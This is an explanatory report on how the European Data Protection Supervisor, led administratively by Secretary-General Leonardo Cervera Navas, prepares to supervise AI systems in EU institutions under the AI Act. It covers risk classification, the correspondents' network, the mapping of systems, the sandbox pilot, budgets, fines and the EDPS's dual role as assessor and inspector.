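# Leonardo Cervera Navas and the supervision of AI in the EU institutions

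## Who Cervera Navas is and what the AI Act asks of the EDPS

Leonardo Cervera Navas is a European Union (EU) official who has been Secretary-General of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) since July 2023. The EDPS is the independent authority that checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The AI Act, the EU regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose, also made it the supervisor of the AI of the roughly 80 EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies ("EU institutions" for short), while national authorities supervise the AI that companies and national administrations make or use. Cervera Navas runs the EDPS staff who do this work.

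Cervera Navas has a law degree from the University of Málaga and a master's degree in European law from the University of Granada. According to his official EDPS biography, *Leonardo Cervera Navas*, he joined the European Commission, the EU's executive, in 1999 and has worked in data protection ever since. He was also a fellow at Duke University in North Carolina under a Commission programme. In 2010 he moved to the EDPS as head of the unit for human resources, budget and administration. He became director in 2018 and Secretary-General in July 2023. His career has been in management as much as in law, and the AI plan he published in May 2024 is largely about how to organise the work.

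### The Secretary-General and the Supervisor

In EU law the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is a person, but the name also refers to the institution that person heads, so it is easy to credit a statement to the wrong one. Wojciech Wiewiórowski has been the Supervisor since December 2019. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, jointly appoint the Supervisor for a five-year term (EDPS, 2026).

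The Supervisor alone appointed Cervera Navas to his post. The EDPS's *Rules of Procedure* (2022) are based on Article 54(4) of Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions, under which a secretariat assists the Supervisor and the Supervisor appoints its staff. Until 2023 a director headed the secretariat. Wiewiórowski then reorganised the institution, saying that its tasks had outgrown its methods, and EDPS (2023) announced Cervera Navas as its first Secretary-General.

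EDPS (2023) issued an official list of the Secretary-General's responsibilities that July. Under it, he exercises the powers of the "appointing authority", the EU's term for whoever hires staff and takes formal decisions about their employment. He keeps the secretariat running, coordinates its work and represents the Supervisor externally. He can adopt decisions and other legal documents, but only "as determined by" the Supervisor. He also gives the Supervisor strategic advice, according to Riehle (2023).

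Under that wording, Cervera Navas decides on staffing and how the work is organised. Issuing orders to EU institutions, imposing fines and adopting formal opinions on draft laws remain the Supervisor's responsibility unless the Supervisor has delegated them. Articles and interviews under Cervera Navas's own name are good evidence of what the EDPS's most senior official thinks and is preparing, but they are not binding. Speeches are harder to classify because his duties include external representation. He may well be speaking for the Supervisor when he presents an EDPS plan, but his argument that AI rules continue what Europe began with data protection is his own unless an EDPS document also makes it.

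### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

Most duties under the AI Act depend on how a system is used, so the same software can face heavy rules in one office and almost none in another. The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk.

In its highest risk tier, the AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The emotion recognition ban matters to the EU institutions as employers. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

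High-risk AI systems rank below the banned ones, and the law allows them under strict requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, border control or biometric identification. EU institutions recruit staff and some of them work on borders, so Annex III is likely to matter far more to them than product law.

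The provider of a high-risk system is whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into service. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, secure it against attack, and check before use that it meets these requirements, which is called a conformity assessment. The deployer, who uses the system, has lighter duties. An EU institution can be either, depending on whether it builds a tool or buys one.

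Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers make this assessment themselves, but they must document it and register the system, and the competent authority can ask to see the assessment.

The third level consists of transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images, audio and text. Everything else, which is most AI, is classed as minimal or no risk and has no specific rules. At every level, providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, though since 2026 they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level. General-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT, have their own chapter, which the Commission enforces through its AI Office.

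### The roles of the EDPS

Five provisions of the AI Act define the role of the EDPS. Article 70(9) gives it a general mandate as the competent authority for EU institutions that fall within the law's scope. On its page about the AI Act, the EDPS says it monitors how the institutions implement and comply with the law, and can fine them under certain conditions.

Article 74(9) makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for the EU institutions, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. The term "market surveillance" comes from product safety law, where inspectors look for dangerous toys or machines among goods already on sale. In the EU institutions, the EDPS checks and investigates AI systems in use and can restrict or withdraw them. Any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the EDPS.

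Under Article 43(1), the EDPS is also a notified body, an outside assessor that examines a system before it goes into use. This role is narrow because, among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems (remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition) can require an outside assessor. The EDPS may examine the same biometric system twice, first as its assessor and later as its inspector.

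The other two provisions matter less. Article 65(2) makes the EDPS a non-voting observer on the AI Board, where representatives of the member states coordinate how they apply the law. Article 57(3) lets it set up a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which an EU institution could develop and test a system under the EDPS's guidance. This is optional for the EDPS, but member states must each have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027.

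The EDPS also keeps its older powers over personal data, and the two mandates sometimes overlap. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about high-risk systems through the market surveillance authority, which must publish a list of those bodies. The EDPS's list has three entries: the EDPS itself, the European Ombudsman, and the authority that registers and monitors political parties and foundations at EU level.

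The 2026 amendment to the AI Act affected the division of competence between the EDPS and the AI Office. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over many systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. These include chatbots from the developer of the underlying model, which an office is likely to buy. Under Recital 31 of the amending regulation, the EDPS still supervises any system that an EU institution uses, puts into service or places on the market. However, the new Article 75(1) lists exceptions to the AI Office's competence, and EU institutions are not among them. The EDPS's claim to supervise these systems therefore rests on Article 74(9), which the amendment did not change, and on a recital, which guides interpretation but is not itself a rule.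 The legislators' intention is clear, but including the exception in Article 75(1) would have been safer.

### When the duties apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

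The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows an official "harmonised" standard, its system is legally presumed to comply. Without such standards, providers have to work out for themselves what the requirements mean in practice. The European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then a second one that August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The amending regulation also cites the slow creation of national authorities.

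The regulation and the timeline together give this calendar:

| Date | What applies | Consequence for the EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; AI literacy | EU institutions must already comply |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapters on governance and penalties | Competent authority, with a power to fine; observer on the AI Board |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules | Market surveillance authority; option to run a sandbox |
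| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | One more practice to police |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III uses | Main body of supervision begins, including assessment of biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products | Last group of systems comes under the rules |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for most older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Older systems must comply |

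The EDPS gained its inspection powers sixteen months before the high-risk requirements start to apply in December 2027, and it will have the most to inspect under those requirements. Until then it can enforce the bans and the transparency duties, but it cannot fault a recruitment tool for failing the high-risk requirements.

High-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Under the interpretation in the amending regulation, this grace period also covers later units of the same design if one unit of that type and model was lawfully on the market before that date. An EU agency could therefore buy a border-control tool in 2028, and its provider would have until 2030 to make it comply, provided that the first unit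 went on sale before December 2027 and the design had stayed the same.

### A Supervisor without a new mandate

The EDPS received these powers while its own leadership was unsettled. Wiewiórowski's five-year term ended on 5 December 2024, and he has stayed on because Parliament and the Council cannot agree on a successor. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the Commission was late in approving a shortlist, which pushed the candidates' hearings into January 2025. Parliament's civil liberties committee then ranked four candidates in a secret ballot. The European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog* lists 32 votes for Gencarelli, a long-serving Commission official, 30 for François Pellegrini, 26 for Wiewiórowski and 11 for Anna Pouliou.

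The member states backed Wiewiórowski, who had come third, for another term, and neither side changed its position in two rounds of negotiation, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council unable to agree on appointment*. Euronews (2025) reported that a think tank and a group of privacy academics had raised questions about Gencarelli's candidacy. Gencarelli had spent 12 years in managerial posts on data protection at the Commission, one of the institutions the EDPS supervises.

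The deadlock continued into 2026. When Wiewiórowski (2026) presented *Annual Report 2025* to Parliament in May 2026, he referred to "yet another year of this prolonged term". On 8 October 2026 Kelber (2026), formerly Germany's federal data protection commissioner, wrote that Parliament and the Council still could not agree, and that this damages supervisory authorities that are meant to be independent. Kelber had also served as a caretaker, but German law limited that to six months. No successor had taken over by 3 December 2026, when the EDPS website still named Wiewiórowski as Supervisor.

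The post of Secretary-General also changed hands for a time. An organisation chart dated 1 January 2026 (EDPS, 2026) shows Cervera Navas heading the secretariat and Thomas Zerdick heading the supervision and enforcement unit. On 28 January, Zerdick closed the EDPS's Data Protection Day conference as Acting Secretary-General. In his closing remarks, *Data Protection Day 2026*, Zerdick (2026) argued that the EDPS works best with "a clear mandate and a stable institutional horizon". Cervera Navas was publishing as Secretary-General again by May 2026, and the EDPS website listed him in the post that December.

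## Preparing the EU institutions for the AI Act

Cervera Navas started preparing the EU institutions before the AI Act entered into force. On 14 May 2024 he met the Secretaries-General of the other institutions, the officials who run their administrations, to present the EDPS's plan for AI and discuss a collective approach. He published the plan eight days later. In a short blog post, *It's hatched*, he divided the work into governance, risk management and supervision, and said the EDPS would need more resources to do it.

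The EDPS had no powers under the AI Act at that point, so it could only persuade. It made sense to start with the Secretaries-General because they can assign staff and set up internal bodies without waiting for a legal deadline. The plan has no timetable or targets, and several of its proposals are worded as things that "could" or "should" happen, but it is specific enough to compare with what the EDPS and the institutions did next.

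### Correspondents from many professions

At the meeting, the Secretaries-General told Cervera Navas that they were already setting up AI boards, task forces and focus groups. He wanted to connect these through a network of "AI correspondents". Its members would include lawyers, data protection specialists and AI experts, as well as people who know about human rights, ethics, intellectual property and risk management.

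His main reason was that AI had spread well beyond IT departments, into areas such as graphics, video and speech. A press office that generates images may face copyright problems, and a personnel office that uses software to rank job applicants may unknowingly discriminate against some of them. A data protection lawyer could miss both problems, since neither is mainly about whether the office may hold the data.

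Cervera Navas also linked the mix of professions to bias, saying that AI tools depend on large amounts of information and should reflect a diverse society. This argument is weaker because a varied group of officials cannot change the data an outside company used to train its model, though it may ask better questions when an institution chooses or tests a tool. People from different professions can also have very similar backgrounds.

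### Deciding what counts as high-risk

Cervera Navas asked the institutions to be pragmatic about risk management. "If everything is deemed high risk, there will be paralysis in our actions", he wrote, but he added that leaving real risks unaddressed would have serious consequences. If an institution put a tool that summarises meetings through the same checks as one that screens asylum claims, it would have less time to check the asylum tool, and staff might give up on useful tools.

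The AI Act limits how far this pragmatism can go. The law lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, so an institution cannot classify a recruitment tool as low-risk to avoid paperwork. Institutions can use their judgement mainly when it is unclear whether a system falls within a listed use or whether the provider can rely on the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk. For a long time, they had little official help with these cases. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, in May, according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*.

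Cervera Navas suggested that all the institutions could share one set of checklists, guidelines and instructions. Part of this has existed since November 2025, when the EDPS published guidance on assessing the data protection risks of AI systems that an institution develops, buys or deploys. The guidance includes separate checklists for development and procurement. The National Law Review noted that the EDPS issued it as data protection supervisor and not as market surveillance authority. An institution that completes the checklists has therefore considered matters such as accuracy, security and how much personal data the system uses, but has not shown that the system meets the AI Act.

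Under the plan, outside suppliers should also have to demonstrate a high level of compliance with the AI Act, which Cervera Navas thought "should be a given". An office that buys a finished product usually cannot see how the developer trained or tested it, so it relies on what the supplier is willing to document. The law will require that documentation for most high-risk systems only from December 2027. Until then, institutions that want it have to negotiate for it in their contracts.

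A small agency has little bargaining power against a large software company. Parisini (2025), a policy officer in the EDPS's AI Unit, suggested in *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs* that the correspondents' network could help institutions buy jointly and agree standard terms for suppliers. Parisini did not present these as things the network had already done.

There is a precedent in data protection. In March 2024 the EDPS found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the rules. The Commission then revised its contractual arrangements, and the other institutions can now use the revised terms, as Wiewiórowski told Parliament in May 2026. So one good contract can raise standards across the institutions. But this one required an investigation and a formal decision, so suppliers may not offer such terms just because institutions ask.

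### The 10 percent comparison

Cervera Navas called on institutions to estimate the cost of risk management and internal compliance for AI tools. He compared this to cybersecurity, which he said is "generally accepted" to take 10 percent of the resources in IT investment. He did not propose a percentage for AI or say whether it should apply to all IT investment or only to AI.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose an institution invests €20 million a year in IT, including €2 million in two AI tools: a writing assistant for all staff and a small system that screens job applicants. Suppose it also borrows the 10 percent figure from cybersecurity.

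| Invented budget line | Yearly spending | 10 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| All IT | €20,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Both AI tools | €2,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Writing assistant | €1,900,000 | €190,000 |
| Applicant screening | €100,000 | €10,000 |

The institution sets aside €2 million for AI risk, as much as the tools cost, if it applies the rate to all IT spending, and €200,000 if it applies the rate only to AI spending.

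The institution cannot tell from either sum where to spend the money. Under the narrower version, the writing assistant would generate €190,000 for risk management and the screening system only €10,000, although recruitment is a high-risk use and helping staff to write letters generally is not. A free chatbot would generate nothing. The cost of compliance depends on what a system does and whom it affects, and the system's price is a poor guide to both.

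The rule of thumb also leaves out work that never appears in an IT budget, such as the hours lawyers and managers spend on an assessment, or the hours staff spend checking a system's output for as long as it is in use. Small agencies would suffer most, because some of these costs are much the same whether an institution has 50 employees or 5,000. The comparison is a useful reminder to budget for compliance before buying, but for an actual figure, an institution would do better to list its systems and estimate the work each one needs.

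### The AI Unit and the network

The EDPS set up an AI Unit in October 2024, five months after the plan. Parisini reported that the unit had seven posts in the 2025 budget and three more moved from elsewhere in the EDPS. That makes ten posts for roughly 80 institutions. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a March speech to members of Parliament, Wiewiórowski (2026) named Sonia Perez Romero as head of the unit and said the EDPS had created it to keep its AI work organisationally independent of its data protection work.

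The correspondents' network took shape at the same time. The EDPS held a preparatory meeting in September 2024 and the first official one on 27 January 2025, six days before the first bans in the AI Act took effect. The January meeting covered the timetable, the roles the law defines and when supervisors become involved. Cervera Navas reported in an EDPS blog post about the meeting that every EU institution had voluntarily named a correspondent, although the AI Act does not mention such a position.

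More than a hundred representatives attended the second meeting, held in Brussels and online on 7 October 2025. They heard a talk on fundamental rights impact assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights, and an update from the Commission's AI Office. The EDPS also launched its regulatory sandbox pilot at the meeting. A third meeting followed on 10 February 2026, while legislators were still negotiating changes to the AI Act.

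According to Parisini, correspondents are meant to advise colleagues on the AI Act, help with risk management and impact assessments, and act as the link to the EDPS. Wiewiórowski says that Secretaries-General and governing boards appointed them. The clearest success of the 2024 plan is that every institution appointed correspondents within about eight months without being legally required to.

The mix of professions is harder to judge. The EDPS's *2025 Annual Activity Report* (2026) describes representatives with legal, technical and policy expertise, a broader mix than lawyers alone, but does not mention the ethicists and human rights specialists Cervera Navas had in mind.

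The EDPS modelled the network partly on that of the data protection officers, which has met since 2004. Every institution must have a data protection officer and needs the EDPS's consent to dismiss that person early. In 2025 the EDPS found that the Committee of the Regions and the European Defence Agency had both dismissed data protection officers without its consent. The AI Act, however, does not provide for correspondents, so it does not protect them. A correspondent who tells the EDPS about a problematic AI system depends on the goodwill of the managers who made the appointment.

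### The mapping of AI systems

The network's first big task was to find out what AI the institutions had. According to Parisini, Cervera Navas met the other Secretaries-General to warn them about prohibited practices, then wrote to the institutions asking for an "informal and high-level mapping" of those practices and of high-risk systems. Wiewiórowski told members of Parliament that a formal letter, probably the same one, went out before 2 February 2025. It asked each institution to check whether it was doing anything the AI Act bans, to stop at once if so, and to report back. No institution reported a prohibited practice.

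The institutions voluntarily provided information about high-risk systems through their correspondents. The exercise covered planned systems as well as those in use. One aim was to get institutions to draw up early inventories of their AI, according to EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions*. The EDPS showed the correspondents preliminary findings in October 2025 so that they could compare their institutions with others, and published the report, *Getting Ready*, on 4 December.

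The exercise found around 186 AI systems in use or planned, according to the EDPS's activity report. The EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026), known as the Compass, gives a less precise figure of "more than one hundred" systems deployed or under development. Neither figure shows how many of the systems are likely to be high-risk.

The potential high-risk uses were concentrated in employment and recruitment, and in what the EU calls the area of freedom, security and justice, which includes borders, asylum and police cooperation. The EDPS has since made study visits to Frontex, the EU's border agency, and Europol, its police agency, to prepare for supervising them.

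Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, was the dominant technology among the systems in the EDPS (2025) report, but other types of machine learning dominated among those that might be high-risk under Annex III. The tools that most officials notice, such as chatbots, are therefore not typical of the systems that will be subject to the strictest rules. This gives some support to Cervera Navas's warning about paralysis, because an institution that concentrated on generative AI could direct most of its effort away from those systems.

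Institutions more often used AI than developed it, and many of the systems were still pilots or in development. Wiewiórowski called the growing reliance on off-the-shelf and generative tools one of the most striking findings. That reliance makes the plan's demand on suppliers more important than it seemed in May 2024, because companies hold much of the evidence a supervisor will want. The early stage of many systems is also an opportunity, since an institution can still reconsider a pilot fairly easily.

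The Compass describes "hybrid" cases in which a system does not clearly belong to one institution, such as when an EU body runs a system using data from member states. Both EU and national laws apply to these cases, and the EDPS expects to need legal clarification before it can decide how to supervise them.

### What a voluntary self-report can miss

A total of 186 systems averages a little over two per institution, which seems low for a group that includes the Commission and Parliament. This may be partly because the exercise was mainly about high-risk uses, so correspondents had less reason to list a transcription tool. The EDPS seems to expect more, as it describes its future task in the Compass as covering "hundreds of AI systems".

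In the EDPS's annual report for 2025, Wiewiórowski noted that staff in EU institutions use tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini for work, in some cases without authorisation. Correspondents can report only what they know about, so an inventory that relies on official channels will often miss unauthorised use. By 2026 the problem was prominent enough for the EDPS to publish a blog post on "Shadow AI". Most such use is probably not high-risk, but it can become so if, for example, a recruiter asks one of these tools to rank CVs.

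Institutions may also misjudge the systems they do report. The mapping took place before the Commission's draft guidelines on classification came out, and some institutions relied on the Article 6(3) exemption. They also reported little profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of people's characteristics or behaviour. A system in an Annex III area that profiles people is always high-risk, so an institution that fails to recognise profiling may wrongly apply the exemption.

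The EDPS has shown concern about this kind of self-assessment elsewhere. When the Commission proposed ending providers' duty to register systems they had judged exempt, the EDPB and EDPS recommended keeping it in their joint opinion. Registration at least lets a supervisor see which exemptions providers have claimed and question the doubtful ones.

The institutions were also reporting to their future inspector, so they had little to gain from volunteering a doubtful case, although the friendly tone of the exercise probably made them more open than a formal investigation would have. They reported no prohibited practices, which is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that there were none, because an institution that had failed to recognise a prohibited practice would not have reported it.

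The results will also go out of date quickly. Since the mapping, institutions have told the EDPS that they are exploring agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. The EDPS can reasonably use the 2025 inventory to choose which agencies to visit first, but it will need to repeat the exercise and check some of the answers itself before it can rely on the totals.

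## Checking AI systems before and after they are put into use

In the last part of the 2024 plan, on supervision, Cervera Navas announced basic procedures for handling complaints, ways for people to assert their data protection rights, and mechanisms to prohibit and sanction banned uses of AI. He said the EDPS would need more resources to do this. By December 2026 the EDPS had the legal powers, a complaint form and a small AI Unit. But when it published the Compass in March of that year, it still had to settle many of the procedures for using those powers.

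### What Cervera Navas announced and what exists

The EDPS has made the most visible progress on complaints, and its website has a complaint form specifically for the AI Act. The data protection rights in the plan needed less work, because people could already complain to the EDPS about how an institution handles their data.

The plan described banned uses more broadly than the AI Act does. Cervera Navas listed biometric categorisation, facial recognition and emotion recognition alongside "other uses banned in the AI Act", and noted that the EDPS had recommended bans during the drafting. The legislators banned only some forms of each, such as emotion recognition at work, and classed most of the rest as high-risk. The EDPS may therefore have to approve some systems the plan seems to treat as forbidden.

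The Compass lists what the EDPS still has to set up in 2026 and 2027: procedures for handling complaints and imposing fines, criteria for inspections, methods for AI audits, a system for incident reports, and rules for approving tests of AI in real conditions. Some of this work had begun, since the EDPS reported developing internal procedures in 2025. But its inspection powers started in August 2026, so it could meet the Compass's schedule and still not be fully ready to use its powers for more than a year.

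The request for resources had mixed results. The EDPS's budget rose by 11 percent in 2025, to just under €27 million, largely because of its new work on AI and cybersecurity. For 2026 it asked for much more and got about half:

| 2026 budget | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff | 26 posts | 12 posts for officials, five of them for the European Data Protection Board, plus five contract agents |
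| Extra spending | 27% | 13.7% |

That left seven new officials' posts for all of the EDPS's own work, of which AI is only one part.

The EDPS was constrained by unfilled posts as well as by money. It left almost 10 percent of its 2025 staff budget, about €1.4 million, unspent, mainly because of these vacancies and the delay in appointing a new Supervisor. It has since drawn up a reserve list of contract agents with AI expertise and hired IT specialists for the AI Unit. AI specialists may be hard to recruit, but vacancies will make it harder for the EDPS to argue for 26 more posts.

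### The sandbox pilot

The EDPS can examine an AI system earliest in a regulatory sandbox, while developers can still change the design easily. EDPS accounts differ on when the sandbox pilot began. The Compass dates the launch to 2025, while Cervera Navas wrote in *Safe and Ethical AI*, a May 2026 blog post, that it had started "earlier this year". According to the activity report, the EDPS prepared the pilot in 2025, in connection with the October meeting of AI Act correspondents, and planned to roll it out in 2026, which explains the difference.

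Wiewiórowski told Parliament that fifteen institutions asked to take part. The EDPS had said it would favour uses that were widespread, risky or novel, and likely to produce lessons for other institutions. It selected a job-matching application developed by the Commission, which Cervera Navas expects to have a significant effect on candidates for EU jobs. The choice fits the criteria well, since recruitment is a high-risk use and every institution hires people. But most of the institutions that applied will have to learn from the Commission's project rather than their own.

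In March 2026 Wiewiórowski said the pilot should also show whether the EDPS could run a proper sandbox with its current staff and technical resources. In a full sandbox under Article 57 of the AI Act, participants who follow the supervisor's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, and they receive a report that they can use as evidence of compliance. The pilot gives the Commission advice without these legal effects.

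### Conformity assessment

For most uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and does not need outside approval. The provider checks its quality management, compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that the system matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration that the system complies.

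Providers of the biometric systems that the EDPS may have to assess can examine their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for those standards. Even then, they may choose an outside assessment instead.

The EDPS cannot know how many assessments it will have to do. Only one standard had been published by October 2026, so most providers would need an outside assessor if the requirements applied today. If the missing standards are published before December 2027, many providers could assess themselves, and the EDPS might have trained specialists it rarely needs.

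In an outside assessment, the EDPS would examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It could also ask for the data used to train and test the system, and run its own tests. If the system passed, the EDPS would issue a certificate valid for up to four years. The EDPS still has to set up a procedure for these decisions and for appeals against them.

### Inspections and complaints

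Once a system is in use, the EDPS can demand documents and data, enter premises, inspect without notice and open investigations. It does not need to wait for a complaint (EDPS, 2025). The correspondents' network is also meant to provide early warnings.

Some institutions run AI on their own computers, while others use private or public clouds. Surprise visits are better suited to the first kind of system, because inspectors who enter an office in Brussels may find that the system runs on a supplier's servers. In that case, the documents that the institution secured in its contract will probably be more useful than the visit.

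Article 85 of the AI Act requires the authority to take complaints into account in its surveillance work and to handle them under its own procedures, but it does not guarantee a decision on each case. If a candidate believes that a recruitment tool ranked her unfairly, her complaint might lead the EDPS to inspect the tool, but she might not get a ruling on her own application. If the tool also misused her personal data, she would do well to file a data protection complaint too, because the EDPS must tell her the outcome of that one.

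The EDPS already has a backlog of data protection complaints. In 2025 it received 133 admissible complaints and concluded 79, and 180 were open at the end of the year. It also received 2,725 complaints outside its remit, up from 555 in 2024, and its staff have to analyse and answer each of them. The EDPS attributes part of the increase to AI tools that direct people to it regardless of who is responsible.

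The AI Act could add to this confusion, because where to send a complaint depends on who built the system and who uses it. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. Complaints about an EU institution's system go to the EDPS, and most others go to national authorities. Few people who have trouble with a chatbot will know whether the company behind it also made the underlying model.

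### Withdrawals and fines

If the EDPS finds that a system breaks the rules, it can order the institution to correct it, restrict its use, or withdraw it altogether. It can also impose a fine under Article 100 after hearing the institution's side. The ceilings are far lower than those that Article 99 sets for companies:

| Infringement | EU institution | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Using a banned practice | €1.5 million | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
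| Breaking most other rules | €750,000 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

For large companies the higher of the two amounts applies, so the real gap can be much wider than the fixed sums suggest.

The difference makes sense because an institution has no turnover or profits, and a large fine would take money from public services. Article 100 requires the EDPS to consider the institution's annual budget and prohibits fines that would affect its effective operation. Fines go to the general EU budget, which also funds most of the institutions, so they largely move public money around.

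A fine of €750,000 is unlikely to deter a body as large as the Commission very much. An order to stop using a system would be more disruptive, and a published finding could embarrass its managers. The Microsoft 365 case suggests that orders can work, but the EDPS closed it only in 2025, the year after its decision. An AI system could affect many applicants or travellers in that time.

Article 100 covers only EU institutions, so if an institution buys a faulty system, the EDPS can fine the institution but not the company that made it. National authorities would have to penalise the company. This gives institutions a reason to demand evidence from suppliers before signing a contract, but it puts the financial risk on the buyer, which knows less about the system than the supplier does.

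### A recruitment tool and a biometric system

The Commission's job-matching application would go through these procedures very differently from a biometric system, such as software an EU agency might buy to compare faces in recorded footage with a watch list. The table assumes that the high-risk requirements apply to both.

| Stage | Commission's job-matching application | Agency's face identification system |
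|---|---|---|
| Provider | The Commission | An outside company |
| Before use | The Commission assesses its own system, with advice from the pilot | The EDPS assesses it, unless the company can and does assess it itself |
| Proof of compliance | The Commission's declaration | The company's declaration and, after an outside assessment, an EDPS certificate |
| Possible reason for an investigation | A candidate complains that the tool ranks older applicants lower | The system wrongly matches a traveller to the watch list |
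| If the system fails | The EDPS can order changes or withdrawal and fine the Commission | The EDPS can order changes or withdrawal, fine the agency and reconsider its own certificate |

The job-matching application is weakly checked before use because, outside the pilot, nobody independent of the Commission has to examine it until it is already affecting candidates. The grace period for older systems could make this worse. If the Commission puts the application into service before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it may have until August 2030 to comply. The pilot is valuable because it lets the EDPS press for the high-risk standards years before it can enforce them.

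The EDPS would examine the face identification system more closely before it was put into use. But if the system made too many false matches from the start, the EDPS's investigators would have to conclude that their colleagues should not have certified it.

### One body as assessor and inspector

In the Compass, the EDPS acknowledges that its double role brings "additional challenges" and promises measures to protect its independence. The double role also means that an inspector with access to the assessment file can start with a good understanding of the system, and that a small institution avoids paying twice for the same expertise. A private assessor would have its own conflict of interest, because it would depend on fees from the companies it assessed.

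The AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities the same double role as the EDPS for biometric systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities. In Recital 35 of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council also made the Commission responsible for assessing certain systems before they reach the market, although its AI Office supervises them afterwards. The legislators evidently think the conflict between the two roles can be managed, but they have left the EDPS to work out how.

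So far the EDPS has concentrated on keeping its AI Unit separate from its data protection staff, and Wiewiórowski has said it may change its rules of procedure to govern cooperation between them. This prevents the data protection staff from obtaining confidential AI files without good reason, but it does not separate assessors from inspectors. To keep those two roles apart, the Compass promises procedures and, "when required", functional separation.

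A unit that started with ten posts will struggle to keep two independent teams, and both would answer to the same Supervisor. At a minimum, the EDPS could bar anyone who helped certify a system from investigating it. It could also ask a national authority to review its findings. The Compass already provides for cooperation with other notified bodies, though mainly to share good practice and apply the criteria consistently.

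The separation from data protection means that, oddly, the EDPS's data protection staff must request documents about a high-risk system under Article 77 from the EDPS as market surveillance authority. In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS supported the aim of streamlining such cooperation. The legislators then clarified that the market surveillance authority should answer without undue delay and that both sides must cooperate. They also left data protection authorities free to use their existing powers to ask an institution directly.

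### Systems shared with member states

Responsibility is harder to trace when an EU agency runs a system on data from national authorities. If a national police force uploaded a blurred photograph to a face-matching system at Europol and this led to a false match, the EDPS could examine Europol's system, but a national authority would normally examine what the police did. Each supervisor could find no fault in the part it checked while false matches continued.

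Data protection authorities have dealt with this problem before. The EDPS and its national counterparts work together in the Coordinated Supervision Committee, which covers Europol and large databases such as the Schengen and visa information systems. The closest equivalent under the AI Act is a cooperation group for all market surveillance authorities, of which the EDPS is a full member. But it deals with market surveillance in general, so the authorities would still need to agree on who inspects which part of a given system.

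The EDPS and the national supervisors may already know each other, because for some high-risk uses, including border management, member states must appoint either a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. A joint inspection procedure for shared systems would be a sensible next step, but the EDPS does not propose one in the Compass.

### Bought-in generative AI and the AI Office

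When an institution buys a chatbot, the EDPS can check how staff use it and whether it meets the transparency rules. If a fault comes from the general-purpose model the chatbot is built on, which the AI Office supervises, the EDPS will need the AI Office's help to find or fix it.

The EDPS wants to build its own technical knowledge through a "Centre of Excellence", in which some of its staff would follow AI research, explore auditing tools and turn the results of the sandbox into guidance. This should help it test a chatbot's behaviour without relying entirely on the supplier. But the centre would draw on the same small staff who carry out inspections and assessments, and it cannot give the EDPS authority over the model.

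The EDPS also plans to coordinate regularly with the AI Office, whose position is awkward because it is part of the Commission and the EDPS supervises the Commission's AI systems. In the Compass, the EDPS stresses that its independence extends to those systems in particular. Under the 2026 amendment, national authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a system under the office's exclusive supervision, and the office must tell them within four months whether it will. Recital 34 mentions only national authorities, so the deadline may not apply to requests from the EDPS.

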